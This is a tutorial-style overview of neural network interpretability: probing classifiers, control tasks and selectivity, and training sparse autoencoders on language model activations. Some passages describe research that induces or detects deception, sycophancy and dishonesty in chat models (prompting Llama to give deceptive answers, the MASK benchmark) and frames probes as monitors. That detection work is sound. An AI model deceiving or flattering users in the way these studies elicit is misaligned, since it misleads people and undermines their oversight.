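# Probing and feature discovery: finding out what a neural network represents

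## What probes and feature discovery ask of a network

Probing and feature discovery are two families of methods for finding out what a neural network represents. To build a probe, a researcher chooses a property, collects examples labelled for it, and trains a small classifier to read the property from the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Feature discovery doesn't use labels. An algorithm looks for components that recur in those same numbers, and the researcher then has to work out what each component stands for. Both serve interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. This study is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers design the training procedure without deciding what the model will learn from it.

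### One sentence inside a language model

A language model given the sentence "We tied up the boat and sat on the bank" first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. At this stage "bank" has the same numbers as it would in a sentence about mortgages. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Each module adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Attention can carry information from "boat" to "bank", so after a few layers the numbers at "bank" can differ from those for a bank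 that lends money. The model predicts the next token from the total after the last layer.

An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token position. The sentence above has about eleven tokens, so a model with 32 layers produces 352 residual-stream activations while processing it. If each activation contains 4,096 numbers, it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

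A concept is a property that people can name and label, such as "this 'bank' is the edge of a river" or "this is a date". A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. A feature may match a concept, but a network might equally have one feature that covers river banks, beaches and quays, or separate features for two uses of "bank" that no dictionary distinguishes.

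Features are hard to define more precisely than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too loose, because it admits mixtures such as "cat plus car" as readily as "cat" and "car". Counting only what people understand is too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that nobody has described yet. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, meaning a single coordinate of a layer's output. They concede that this is slightly circular. In practice, researchers can check a probe against its labels, but they have no list of a trained language model's true features to check the results of discovery against.

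Most work of both kinds assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed vector along which the feature's strength varies. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where each d is the direction of one feature and each a is its strength on this input. An early sign of such structure came from word embeddings that assign every word one fixed vector: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". There is also a mechanical reason to expect it. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature stored along a direction in a single step.

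The assumption that a feature is a single direction has exceptions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Engels and others in which days and months lie on circles within two-dimensional planes, which no single direction can capture. Researchers still dispute whether these circles are basic or a by-product of simpler features. The assumption is best treated as an approximation that often works.

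### Two questions and one formula

A researcher can ask whether a particular concept is readable from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote this question as a template in which the researcher fills the blank: is there any information about factor ___ in this part of the model? They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, since a probe measures the network without changing it.

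In their tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the raw input got 99% of held-out images wrong, while a probe after the last block of layers got 31% wrong. The error fell almost steadily in between. No layer can add information about the image that the pixels did not already contain, so the error falls because later layers rearrange the information until a weighted sum can separate the classes. A probe's score therefore depends on the form in which the network holds the information, and a low score can mean that the information is there in a form the probe cannot use.

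The other question is which units would rebuild the activations. The researcher names no concept, and an algorithm instead learns a dictionary, a long list of directions chosen so that any given activation is close to a sum of a few of them, suitably scaled. The method is motivated by the observation that each sentence in a library touches on only a few of the library's many topics. If the network likewise builds each activation from a few of its many features, then the directions that rebuild the activations using the fewest at a time may be the directions of the features.

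These sound like very different undertakings, but the working part is nearly the same in both. A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept computes one weighted sum of the activation's numbers, w·x + b, and converts it to a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the output agrees with the labels. The usual tool for discovery is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give its encoder as

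fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

with one such line for each dictionary entry i. ReLU is the rectifier: it leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ,

where c is a constant vector. Training makes the squared distance between x and x̂ small while penalising the total size of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. An entry of the dictionary together with its activation fᵢ(x) is a latent.

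A small example shows how similar a probe and a latent are. Let the activation be x = (2, −1, 0.5), the weights w = (1, 0, 2) and the constant b = −1.5. The weighted sum is 2 + 0 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5. Used as a probe, this gives a probability of about 0.82 that the concept is present. Used as a latent, it gives an activation of 1.5, and the decoder adds 1.5 times the latent's direction to the reconstruction. With b = −4, the sum would be −1. The probe would then give a probability of 0.27, while the latent's activation would be 0 and add nothing to the reconstruction.

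Each latent is therefore mathematically the same kind of detector as a probe, but for a concept that nobody chose. Probes are trained separately, each on its own labels, while latents are trained jointly. Each latent learns to reconstruct what the others miss, so what it detects depends on how many others are in the dictionary. A latent also has two vectors instead of a probe's one: wᵢ determines when it fires, and dᵢ determines what it adds to the reconstruction. A probe's label gives it a name from the start, but someone has to find a name for each latent.

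Researchers use these words inconsistently, which can mislead newcomers. Templeton and colleagues call the entries of their dictionaries features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use "feature" for any single number in a representation, and Barez and colleagues let "concept" include information that people have no words for. Shi and colleagues use the safer term "latent" for a dictionary entry, because its match with a feature of the network still has to be established.

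### Why single neurons were not enough

A network's neurons are ready-made units of analysis, and much early interpretability work examined them one at a time. This makes sense within an MLP, because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with neurons. In image networks, for example, researchers found neurons that respond cleanly to curves. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way. If one rotated the whole space and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the coordinates would be entirely different but the network would behave identically.

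Even inside MLPs, however, many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. To explain this, Elhage and colleagues proposed the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

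"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a tiny network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

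Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, in which a network stores two features as a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the other. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs if p is 1%. Without the ReLU, the best linear estimate of either feature from h explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU in an SAE's encoder therefore matters for recovering features. Linearity is less of a problem here for a probe that only has to answer yes or no, because with its threshold at h = ½ it makes the same few mistakes as ReLU(h).

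It is less certain how far large language models rely on superposition. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for these models, and polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample in which two features start on separate neurons and are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition.

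Either explanation is a reason to study directions rather than single neurons. When the researcher already knows the concept, a probe can use labels to find its direction. Otherwise, the researcher needs a method that proposes directions. Classical techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. If the network uses superposition to represent more features than that, giving each feature its own entry requires an overcomplete dictionary, which has more entries than the space has dimensions.

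### Two lines of work

Probing began with word embeddings. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) proposed a multilingual evaluation that would also give insight into how the embedding space is organised. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015) showed that an ordinary supervised regression could retrieve database-style facts, such as a country's population, from word vectors with reasonable accuracy. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, names these as perhaps the first probing studies. In 2016 researchers moved on to hidden layers. Shi, Padhi and Knight read grammatical properties from the internal states of a translation system, and Alain and Bengio did the equivalent for image classifiers. A large literature on linguistic properties followed, but researchers increasingly doubted what a good score proves, so they began to use control tasks.

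Dictionary learning started in neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained an algorithm to describe natural images with few active components, and the components came to resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016, final version 2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied the idea to language, describing 300-dimensional word embeddings with about 2,000 directions, at most five per word. For "tie", one direction was close to "trousers" and "blouse", another to "scoreline" and "goalless", and a third to "cables" and "wiring". A fifth, close to "operatic" and "soprano", was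 a mistake, as the method's last one or two choices often were. This older method solves a new optimisation problem for every vector. An SAE uses a trained encoder instead, so its dictionary entries, unlike those of the older method, are detectors in the sense described above. Two 2023 papers, with Hoagy Cunningham and Trenton Bricken as first authors, applied SAEs to small language models and found latents for such things as Arabic text. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and one responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others have applied SAEs outside language, for instance to chess-playing networks in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024).

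### The first decision

Before choosing a model, a layer or a tool, a researcher has to settle whether the concept is already known and labelled or whether the aim is to learn what is there. Peng and colleagues describe the difference in terms of inputs and outputs. The question "Is this the name of a basketball player?" takes a concept as its input, while "What do the headlines that attract readers have in common?" should produce one as its output. That concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, that the researcher could not have singled out in advance. For the basketball question, the researcher can collect names, label them and fit a probe. Barez and colleagues likewise regard probes as the more direct instrument once the concept is fixed. For the headlines question, there is no concept label to train a probe on, but a dictionary can at least supply candidates. Researchers also commonly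 have a concept they can describe but no labelled examples of it, in which case they need to start by labelling some.

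## Training a probe and judging its accuracy

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples it receives, so choosing the examples is much of the work. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, wanted to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. They put each of 306 true statements into the assistant's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each statement so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. Because the instruction names the behaviour, they gave the probe activations only from the shortened statement, which in one example took up seven of 56 tokens.

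Those seven tokens are the same in both versions, so the probe can't succeed by detecting words in them. It might still detect information about the word "deceptive" that attention has copied from earlier tokens, which is one reason to test a probe on material built differently.

The negative examples need as much thought as the positive ones. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim, and 29% of Bajwa and Poesio's negatives for it were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that detected agreement in general would get these wrong.

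### From a text to one score

The researcher next picks a layer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) probed three chat models at a layer about 44% of the way through, chosen in advance. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. When they later tried ten depths, the average AUC at their chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best in every model. The best layer may differ for other concepts, so Bajwa and Poesio compared layers by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn. Choosing the layer by its score on the final test would inflate that score.

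A text has one label but many activations, one per token. The simplest solution is to read only the last token, which in a left-to-right model is the only one that can draw on the whole text. Another is to score every token and take the mean:

f(X) = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. A mean can bury a brief signal. If one token in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0, the text scores 0.05.

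An attention-pooled probe learns which tokens to weigh. In its simplest form it has two learned vectors, q and v:

f(X) = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·xⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ).

The weights aⱼ add up to 1. If q·x is 6 at the telling token and 0 at the other 99, that token gets a weight of about 0.80, and the text scores 4 instead of 0.05. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) pass each activation through a small MLP and then use several such pairs of vectors.

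The extra flexibility doesn't always help. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did consistently worse than mean pooling when the training data were unbalanced, perhaps because rare positives do little to train the probe to find the right tokens. Sadeghi and Becker got better results from the last token than from taking the maximum over tokens, for both truthfulness and sentiment. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best pooling method depended on the behaviour and the data.

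### Fitting and testing the direction

For a single activation, a linear probe outputs the probability p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Logistic regression, the standard way to fit it, chooses w and b to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. If the probe gives a probability of 0.82 and the concept is present, the example adds about 0.2 to the sum. If the concept is absent, it adds about 1.7.

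The last term penalises large weights. Some constraint of this kind is needed because the activations have so many dimensions. Bajwa and Poesio's 306 statements yield 612 examples, about 490 of which are used for training, and each example is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Unless the points line up in special ways, a flat boundary can separate up to 4,097 of them under any labelling, even a random one. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the probe has found a real pattern.

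Bajwa and Poesio also used a probe that needs no iterative training. Its direction runs from the average negative activation to the average positive one:

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

When examples come in matched pairs, subtracting one class's mean from the other's cancels whatever the members of each pair share. But the difference of means ignores how widely each class spreads. Fisher's discriminant corrects for this by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

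In a two-dimensional example with Gaussian classes, the class means differ by (1, 1), and the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The difference of means weighs both coordinates equally and reaches an AUC of 0.75. Fisher's direction, (0.25, 4), relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate and reaches 0.93. As Sadeghi and Becker note, logistic regression would approach the same direction with unlimited data, provided the two classes have the same covariance. With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so they add a constant to its diagonal. The larger the constant, the closer the result is to the difference of means.

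Theory does not determine which probe to use on real data. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, logistic regression was the better probe for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but not sycophancy.

The researcher then tests the probe on examples that were not used to fit it. Near-duplicates have to go in the same set, so Bajwa and Poesio held out 20% of the facts, which kept both versions of a statement together. Measuring accuracy also requires a threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on a separate validation set, and no prompt appeared in more than one of their training, validation and test sets. AUC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores.

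### Is 87.8% a good score?

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether this is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with. If 90% of the test examples are negative, a rule that always predicts negative scores 90%, which beats the probe without using the network at all. This majority-class baseline takes almost no computation.

A more demanding baseline is a network with random weights. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. The probes scored 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network fed the same embeddings. Random layers mix word vectors without erasing them, and a word's identity usually reveals its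 part of speech. Most of the 97.2% was therefore available before the recurrent layers were trained.

A skyline is the upper reference point for a probe's accuracy. It can be human performance, the best published result, or the score of a model trained directly on the text for the same task. Suppose the skyline is 89% and a probe reaches 87.8%. If a random network reaches 85%, the probe has gained 2.8 of the 4 points between the random network and the skyline, but if the random network reaches only 60%, it has gained 27.8 of 29.

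Positive and negative examples from different collections may also differ in style or length. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore compares probes for whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of questions.

### Control tasks and selectivity

These baselines don't measure how much the probe itself has learned. A flexible probe could recognise each word from its activation and memorise the word's usual tag, even if the network had no representation of grammar. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this capacity to memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags, and used it wherever the word occurred. For example, "run" might always be tagged as an adjective and "the" as a plural noun. A probe can learn these tags only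 by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe is 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on meaningless ones. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's about what ELMo represents. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on real tags and restored much of the probe's selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and meaningless tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training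 and was then the usual way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from that layer, which is closer to the embeddings.

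On the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence depends on, the large multilayer probe scored 92.3% on real labels and 93.0% on control labels. This selectivity of −0.7 doesn't mean that ELMo lacks syntax. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two models from Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. Selectivity for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies was negative in every copy, because the control labels depend only on word identity, which a linear probe can easily read. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the trend is informative even though the sign isn't.

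Belinkov observes that random tags for words make little sense when the label belongs to a whole sentence. The remedy is to identify what a probe could exploit in the task and randomise the labels while preserving it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will help when patched into another run. States from earlier positions help more often, so a probe might learn position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves only the success rate of each position to learn. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

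### Should a probe be simple or strong?

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and that a probe should be as strong as possible. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the representation R:

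I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label T before seeing the representation R, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's cross-entropy, which is its average loss on test data, estimates an upper limit on H(T|R), because no probe can do better on average than the best possible predictions. On this view, a weak probe gives a worse estimate than a more accurate one because its loss is further above H(T|R).

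Their counterpart to the control task is a control function, which throws away part of the representation. They replaced each activation from BERT, a transformer from 2018, with a fixed vector for the word, taken from a set of embeddings called fastText. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R).

English part-of-speech tags initially had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The fixed vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and BERT reduced it to 0.23, so context contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages, the estimated gain from context was slightly negative. A true gain can't be negative, because discarding part of a representation never adds information, so even the strongest trained probes were evidently still some way from ideal.

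Pimentel and colleagues also prove that, by their argument, a perfect probe could reveal facts about English and none about BERT. If BERT gives every sentence a distinct set of activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that researchers should work out how to measure how easily information can be extracted from activations.

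Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction between a representation that encodes the labels and a probe that learns the task. They split the probe's loss into

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL,

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a well-fitted probe. For one fixed representation, Pimentel and colleagues are right that a smaller KL simply means a better estimate. When a researcher compares two layers, however, a difference in loss could come from either term.

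Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that, under idealised randomisation, selectivity (measured by cross-entropy) and information gain have nearly the same error. They report that the two criteria also agree in practice, but their evidence for this is weak. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings.

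Ease of extraction became measurable with Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label that a shared probe predicts with probability 0.5 costs one bit to send, and one that it predicts with probability 0.9 costs 0.15. At first they have no trained probe, so Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without one. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

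L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | its activations),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels and pᵢ is the probe after round i. The code is short if the probe predicts well after seeing little data. An alternative method counts the cost of sending the probe's weights explicitly.

By this alternative method, the part-of-speech labels for ELMo's first layer took 85 kilobits to encode and the random control labels took 470, although the probe's accuracies were much closer, at 97.5% and 91.9%. At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163, which correctly identifies the real tags as the easier pattern. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy ranked ELMo's first layer above its second with one random seed and below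 it with another, while the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart.

The choice of probe depends on the claim being tested. Someone who only wants to know whether sensitive information could leak from an activation should use the strongest probe available. Someone testing a claim about how a network organises information should use a simple probe or measure description length.

### Word identity and grammar

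Even a simple probe with good controls can be right for a misleading reason. The word "the" has only one part of speech, so a linear probe can get its part of speech right just by detecting the word. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) separates word identity from part of speech with an encoding probe, which reverses the direction of prediction by predicting the activations from properties that people understand.

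They describe each token with two sets of numbers. A fastText vector stands for the word, and a list of grammatical properties gives its part of speech, its role in the sentence and its place in the syntax tree. A linear regression predicts the activation from both sets together, and its error is the unexplained variance,

UV = 1 − R²,

the share of the variation in activations that the regression misses. They then refit it without the grammatical properties. If grammar mattered only through its correlation with words, the word vectors would make up for the loss and UV would stay the same.

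In BERT, removing the grammatical properties raised the unexplained variance (UV), so grammar accounts for some variation that the word vectors do not. Removing the word vectors raised UV more. The pattern was the same in two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, but the effects were smaller.

The method also puts different properties on a common scale, which ordinary probes cannot do. Probes on wav2vec2 recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3%, both adjusted for class sizes. But removing the speech sounds from the regression raised UV more than removing the speaker did. A probe can recover a property accurately even when that property accounts for little of what an activation contains.

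These results depend on which properties the researchers included and how they encoded them. A fixed fastText vector can't capture how a word's meaning shifts between sentences, so some of the variation credited to grammar may come from meaning in context. The regression also captures only linear relationships. Like an ordinary probe, it is correlational, so it can't show whether the network uses the information.

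### When positive examples are rare

Some concepts have almost no positive examples. A developer who wants to detect dishonesty in a well-behaved model may have three confirmed cases and thousands of ordinary replies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, asked whether to train a probe on all the negatives or on equal numbers of positives and negatives. They used two tasks, spam detection with 1,750 negatives and dishonesty detection with 340. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it has shown it believes.

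They weighted the loss for their linear probes so that both classes counted equally overall. With five spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, an error on a spam email counts 350 times as much as an error on an ordinary one.

With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with balanced training. These averages cover the five best-scoring probes, so a typical design may gain less. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains fell to 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty. The extra negatives probably help because they give the probe a better sample of how ordinary activations vary.

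The extra negatives helped much less when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, raising AUC by only 0.012 and lowering recall by 0.031. Recall here is the share of spam caught when the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of legitimate messages, which is closer than AUC to how a monitor would operate. Doubling the number of positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. With ten or twenty times as many, performance fell, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

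Even three positive examples require someone to have recognised and labelled the concept. Belinkov points out that this makes probing depend on existing datasets, which are often in English and cover a limited range of properties, and on researchers' expectations about which properties are important in the network. For example, probing BERT for parts of speech shows how easily they can be read from its representations, but it can't reveal a distinction that BERT represents and grammarians haven't named.

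## Learning a dictionary of features without labels

To find distinctions that nobody has named, a researcher has to begin with the activations alone. Dictionary learning then has to work out both the directions dⱼ and the strengths zⱼ in the sum

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with most of the zⱼ equal to zero.

If most strengths did not have to be zero, the problem would have infinitely many solutions. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), one can mix the directions in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the strengths without changing the activations.

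An SAE learns the directions together with the encoder that computes the strengths. If x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction, training minimises the average, over many activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

The second term is known as the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight against the squared error. Penalising the number of nonzero strengths would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Training can lower the L1 penalty without reducing the number of nonzero strengths, because halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues prevented this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Others fix every direction's length at 1.

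### Training step by step

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a recipe that a small research group could afford. They took residual-stream activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open 26-layer model from Google released in 2024. Each activation has 2,304 numbers. They made the dictionary 32 times as wide, which gives 73,728 latents. Each latent has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, so the SAE has about 340 million weights.

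The decoder directions start out random. Gemma then processes ordinary web text in passages of 512 tokens, and the SAE receives the resulting activations in batches of about 4,100. For each batch, the encoder computes the strengths, the decoder rebuilds the activations, and an optimiser adjusts the SAE's weights to lower the loss. Gemma's weights stay fixed. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens, or about 122,000 batches, which took about 12 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip. They trained each design at five levels of sparsity, which took about 60 hours per design.

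Templeton and colleagues added a step before training, multiplying all the activations by one constant so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. Without this step, the effect of a given λ would depend on the activations' scale, because the squared error grows with the square of that scale and the penalty grows only in proportion to it.

Researchers track three numbers while training an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the activations' total variance, so it is 0 for an SAE that does no better than always predicting the mean and 1 for a perfect one. The third number is the share of latents that are dead, meaning they never fire. A ReLU latent that does not fire on any input receives no gradient, so it usually stays dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead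 if it did not fire on any of 10 million tokens. They found that 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in their dictionary of 4 million, and 65% in their dictionary of 34 million.

Shi and colleagues describe OpenAI's remedy for dead latents. Each encoder vector starts equal to its decoder vector, and an extra loss trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Up to 90% of latents died in large dictionaries without these measures, but only 7% died with them in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

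### What the variants change

The L1 penalty makes latents sparse, but it also makes them too weak. Suppose an activation is three times a direction of length 1, and one latent has learned that direction. The loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent is 2.5 instead of 3, so the reconstruction is always too short. Any latent whose true strength is below 0.5 becomes zero.

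The Gated SAE removes this shrinkage by using separate paths to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly. The penalty applies only to the first path. At many sites in a network, the Gated SAE reconstructed activations as well as the ReLU design did, with about half as many active latents. Most of the gain came from better directions rather than from correcting the latents' strengths. In a blind comparison, human raters found its latents about as interpretable as the ReLU design's.

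TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values the encoder computes for each input. The researcher can therefore set L0 directly, without searching for the λ that produces it. However, every input gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or part of a dense technical phrase. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so k is the average number per input. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes on any value above it unchanged. It penalises the number of active latents directly, using an approximate gradient to handle the discontinuities at the thresholds.

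The table applies these rules to two invented inputs with four latents each. The L1 row assumes that the latents' directions do not overlap.

| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Values before selection | 5, 3, 2, 0.3 | 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
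| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU give the same result here, but BatchTopK's result for input A depends on input B because it compares activations across the batch. Researchers therefore replace this comparison with a fixed threshold after training.

The Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested dolls, divides its latents into nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group contains only the first few latents, and the largest is the full dictionary. Because the early latents must also reconstruct the activation without the later, more specific ones, they have to cover general properties. This reduces absorption, where a general latent does not fire because a specific one fires in its place.

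An ordinary SAE is trained to minimize squared error, which gives most weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, even if the variation barely affects the model's output. The loss for an end-to-end SAE instead compares the model's predictions before and after the reconstruction replaces the original activation. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction hardly changed the output. An end-to-end SAE that also had to match later activations had two latents around that direction. When end-to-end SAEs were trained only to match the output, different random seeds led to different latents.

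Korznikov and colleagues chose BatchTopK and JumpReLU as their main designs because both are popular and do best on SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs. The evidence doesn't support a full ranking of SAE designs. Shi and colleagues found that published comparisons of Gated and TopK SAEs differ in dictionary width, how they measure reconstruction and how they treat dead latents.

### Choosing the layer, the text, the width and L0

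Many researchers can use published SAEs instead of training their own. Gemma Scope, a public collection, has more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. How an SAE was designed and trained still matters to anyone who downloads it, because those choices limit which features it can contain.

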